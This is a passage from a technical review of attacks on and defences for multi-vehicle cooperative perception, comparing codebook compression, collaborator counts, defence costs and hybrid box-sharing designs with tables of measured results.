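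CodeFilling's codebook is the best evidence that one design choice can both save bandwidth and improve robustness. Wang and colleagues investigated why by adding perturbations developed on HEAL and STAMP at two points in CodeFilling. AP stayed at about 0.85, close to the 0.876 without an attack, when they added the perturbations before the system replaced the features with codebook entries, but it fell to about 0.4 when they added them afterwards. The codebook therefore protects the ego vehicle only if the vehicle accepts just an index and looks up the entry itself, rather than accepting finished feature values.

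Codebooks make bounding boxes less precise. *Residual Vector Quantization For Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent Perception* (2025) says that its codebook method may lose accuracy at IoU thresholds above 0.7.

They also can't protect a car that only the malicious sender sees. The table shows the share of detected objects that HetPoison removed in simulation, grouped by which vehicles could see them.

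| System | Seen by both sides | Seen only by the ego vehicle | Seen only by collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 76% | 39% | 89% |
| STAMP | 92% | 51% | 88% |
| CodeFilling | 18% | 13% | 98% |
| GenComm | 8% | 2% | 89% |

CodeFilling and GenComm look robust overall because most objects in the test were visible to both sides. For hidden objects, which are the main reason to cooperate, they did no better than the other methods. An attacker can keep such an object undetected by suppressing evidence of it in the features it shares, and no compression method can restore the missing evidence.

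Resistance to packet loss doesn't solve this either. With 90% of packets lost, *LR-V2X* (2026) had the best overall accuracy of the methods it compared on DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real, while using 64 times less bandwidth than full feature maps. But random losses usually leave some evidence of each car, whereas an attacker can withhold every cell that contains one.

### Adding collaborators

More collaborators raise accuracy and dilute a false message, but they also make it more likely that one of them is malicious. If a share p of senders is malicious and they are independent, the chance that at least one of n collaborators is malicious is

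1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, that is 1% for one collaborator and 4.9% for five.

The last two columns estimate the net effect. They weight Tu and colleagues' AP@0.7 scores for V2VNet with zero to three attackers by how likely each number of attackers is.

| Collaborators | Chance of an attacker at p = 1% | Average AP at p = 1% | Average AP at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 88.8 | 79.0 |
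| 5 | 4.9% | 92.1 | 84.1 |

Adding collaborators is worthwhile on this measure even if one sender in ten is malicious. But V2VNet averages its messages, which dilutes a false one. In two of the models that fuse messages with attention, the SOMBRA attack removed a chosen object about 99% of the time. If extra honest vehicles don't lower that rate, going from one collaborator to five makes a successful removal almost five times as likely.

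Assuming independence is also optimistic where vehicles share software. The 4.9% applies to one group of five, while a car that meets 100 different collaborators in a day has a 63% chance of meeting at least one attacker.

The choice of defence depends partly on the number of attackers. LUCIA works against one attacker but fails against two. If 1% of senders are malicious, the chance of two or more attackers among five independent collaborators is 0.1%. If 5% are malicious, it is 2.3%.

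Some collaborators add little accuracy. On the real recordings of V2X-Real, Wang and colleagues replaced one collaborator's honest message with zeros, and AP@0.5 changed by at most 0.011. When the same collaborator attacked, HEAL lost more than half of its score. An ego vehicle that accepts messages from every available sender may therefore take on a large risk for almost no gain. It could give priority to senders that see parts of the road it can't, though these are also the hardest to check. Extra senders also divide the radio channel, so each has to send a smaller message.

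### What defences cost

Even a perfect defence loses the data that the malicious vehicle would have sent if it were honest. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues measured this loss on OPV2V with PointPillars and V2VNet. AP@0.7 was 0.85 when all senders were honest and 0.80 when only the attacker was excluded. STTrust scored 0.77 because it also rejected some honest messages. Rejecting every sender gave 0.57. On V2XSet, excluding only the attacker lowered AP@0.7 from 0.79 to 0.72. On V2V4Real, where the honest partner had slightly lowered accuracy, exclusion did not reduce it.

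Whether a defence improves average accuracy depends on how common attacks are. With no defence, the white-box Pretend Benign attack lowered AP@0.7 from 0.85 to 0.42. Suppose STTrust also lowers AP by 0.03 when every sender is honest, and treat AP as a simple average over frames. If attacks affect a share p of frames, the average is 0.85 − 0.43p without STTrust and 0.82 − 0.05p with it. The two are equal at p = 7.9%. With five collaborators and 1% of senders malicious, an attacker is present only 4.9% of the time, so average AP would be higher without STTrust.

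Without a defence, the ego vehicle under attack had an AP of 0.42, well below the 0.57 it would get by ignoring the other vehicles' data. This is a reason not to choose a defence by average AP. A designer could instead set a minimum AP under attack, then look for the defence that meets it and sacrifices the least performance in normal driving.

Defences take time as well. Lin and colleagues measured the total processing time per frame, in milliseconds, on a desktop graphics card:

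| Defence | PointPillars + V2VNet | SECOND + AttFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 69 |
| FLD | 40 | 77 |
| ROBOSAC | 41 | 164 |
| STTrust | 53 | 89 |
| GLST | 61 | 106 |

All of them fit within a 100-millisecond cycle on the faster model, but ROBOSAC and GLST exceed it on the slower one. These times leave out the radio delay. A slow check that made the ego vehicle fuse messages one frame late would reduce accuracy even with no attacker left. In the same study, a delay of two frames lowered AP@0.7 under perfect exclusion from 0.80 to 0.64.

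The CAD defence needs bandwidth of its own, because vehicles exchange maps of free and occupied space. Zhang and colleagues report a size of around 10 KB per map, about five times that of the smallest good feature messages. Four vehicles sending these maps ten times per second would need 3.2 megabits per second, more than the 0.8 to 2.2 megabits per second that three senders together achieved in the CooperScene radio tests. The whole check took 92 ms on the in-vehicle computer, so a warning would arrive near the end of the 100 ms cycle.

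Vehicles need a defence against attacks even when a poor radio link loses some messages. When Zhang and colleagues dropped 10% of messages at random, their attacks succeeded 10% to 20% less often, but still at least 60% of the time.

### Sending boxes as well

Boxes add little to a message's size. They also fail in a different way from feature maps, which is probably why FPV-RCNN's second stage, which fuses boxes, made it hard to remove objects. Zhang and colleagues tested feature sharing and box sharing separately, and their results give a rough idea of how a hybrid could perform. The last two rows assume that attacks on features and on boxes succeed independently.

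| Rule for accepting an object | Removal succeeds | Spoofing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 99.3% | 90.0% |
| Boxes only | 0.3% | 98.7% |
| Found in either | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| Found in both | 99.3% | 88.8% |

Accepting an object from either source prevents nearly all removals but lets in almost every fake. Requiring both sources to agree barely reduces spoofing and loses the protection against removal. The 0.3% figure is also optimistic because it comes from a very simple attack.

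The "either" rule works best if the planner matches its response to the evidence for each object. It can slow down gently for a car that only one sender reports, and brake hard only when the vehicle's own sensors or a second sender confirm the car.

In the hybrid with the least overhead, the ego vehicle runs the detection head on both its own map and the fused one and keeps the boxes from both, which takes no extra radio capacity. HetPoison could then not erase cars that only the ego vehicle sees. The ego vehicle has to keep the boxes from its own map out of the usual merging step, because a false box with a higher score could delete them there.

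*CoSDH* found that adding boxes from other vehicles also improved accuracy, more so at low bandwidth than at high. That gain was measured, but the security benefit of this kind of hybrid is inferred from FPV-RCNN and from systems that share only boxes.

### A worked choice

Suppose an ego vehicle and three collaborators belong to one fleet, use the same encoder and share 1 megabit per second, which is within the range measured in CooperScene. At ten frames per second, that is 12.5 KB per frame. Keeping a fifth for headers and signatures leaves 10 KB, or 2.5 KB per vehicle. Suppose also that at most one collaborator is malicious, and that it has the whole model and tries to hide a car.

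The 2.5 KB could hold the following:

| Content | KB per frame |
|---|---|
| Coarse feature map with a few detailed patches, as codebook indices | 1.0 |
| 20 boxes with uncertainties, at 23 bytes each | 0.5 |
| Map of free, occupied and unknown space, sent every second frame | 1.1 |

The sizes add up to 2.5 KB before rounding. The last item uses two bits for each of 8,448 cells, or 2.1 KB per map. This map is much coarser than the maps in CAD and would miss small conflicts.

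Judging by Yazgan and colleagues' tests, using 2 KB for features instead of data for checking would raise AP@0.5 by about three points, though the boxes may make up some of that difference.

When a message arrives, the ego vehicle looks up the codebook entries itself and keeps its own detections separate. It uses LUCIA to give less weight to unusual senders. Even when an attacker had trained HetPoison to resemble normal features, LUCIA limited removals on STAMP to 32.5%, compared with 91% in the main test without a defence. STTrust is a poor fit for this design because small position errors make it reject nearly every honest message.

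The ego vehicle treats road it can't see as clear only if two collaborators mark it as free. With at most one attacker, at least one of those reports is honest, though an honest sender can still be mistaken. If only one collaborator can see the road, the ego vehicle drives as if the area might be occupied. This gives up some of the benefit of cooperation, but the attacker can't make the ego vehicle pull out by hiding a car.

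The parts of this design come from separate studies, so the combination still needs testing. The design also depends on the stated threat. With two possible attackers, LUCIA is no longer suitable, and all three collaborators would have to agree that the road is free. With only one collaborator, no other collaborator can confirm what it reports, so the ego vehicle could use those reports as warnings but never as permission to go.

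The available bandwidth matters just as much. Zeng and colleagues put the capacity shared among neighbouring vehicles at about 10 megabits per second for DSRC, an older vehicle radio standard, and 50 to 100 for C-V2X. At 10 megabits per second, each of the four vehicles would have 25 KB per frame, enough for CAD's full 10 KB map and a richer feature message. If a designer planned for that rate but got the rates measured in CooperScene, they would have to drop most of the message, possibly including the data that the defence needs.

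### What a complete evaluation should report

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth | All bytes that leave each vehicle, including requests, boxes, defence data and headers, with the number of senders and the measured delay and loss |
| Normal accuracy | AP@0.5 and AP@0.7 at several message sizes, with the ego vehicle alone as a baseline |
| Hidden objects | The share detected, counted separately for objects that only one collaborator can see |
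| Attack strength | The same attack at every message size, with random noise of equal size and a silent sender for comparison |
| Attacker | What it knows, which messages it receives and how old they are, how long it takes, and results for one and several attackers |
| Type of harm | Added, removed and moved objects separately, with false boxes per frame |
| Cost of the defence | Accuracy with every sender honest, the share of honest messages accepted, and added milliseconds and bytes |
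| Adaptive attack | The harm that remains when the attacker knows the defence and its thresholds |
| Ordinary faults | Results with position errors, delay and packet loss while the defence is running |
| Driving | Needless braking, late braking and collisions in tests where the vehicle reacts |
| Data | Results on real recordings as well as simulation, with the number of honest vehicles in each scene |
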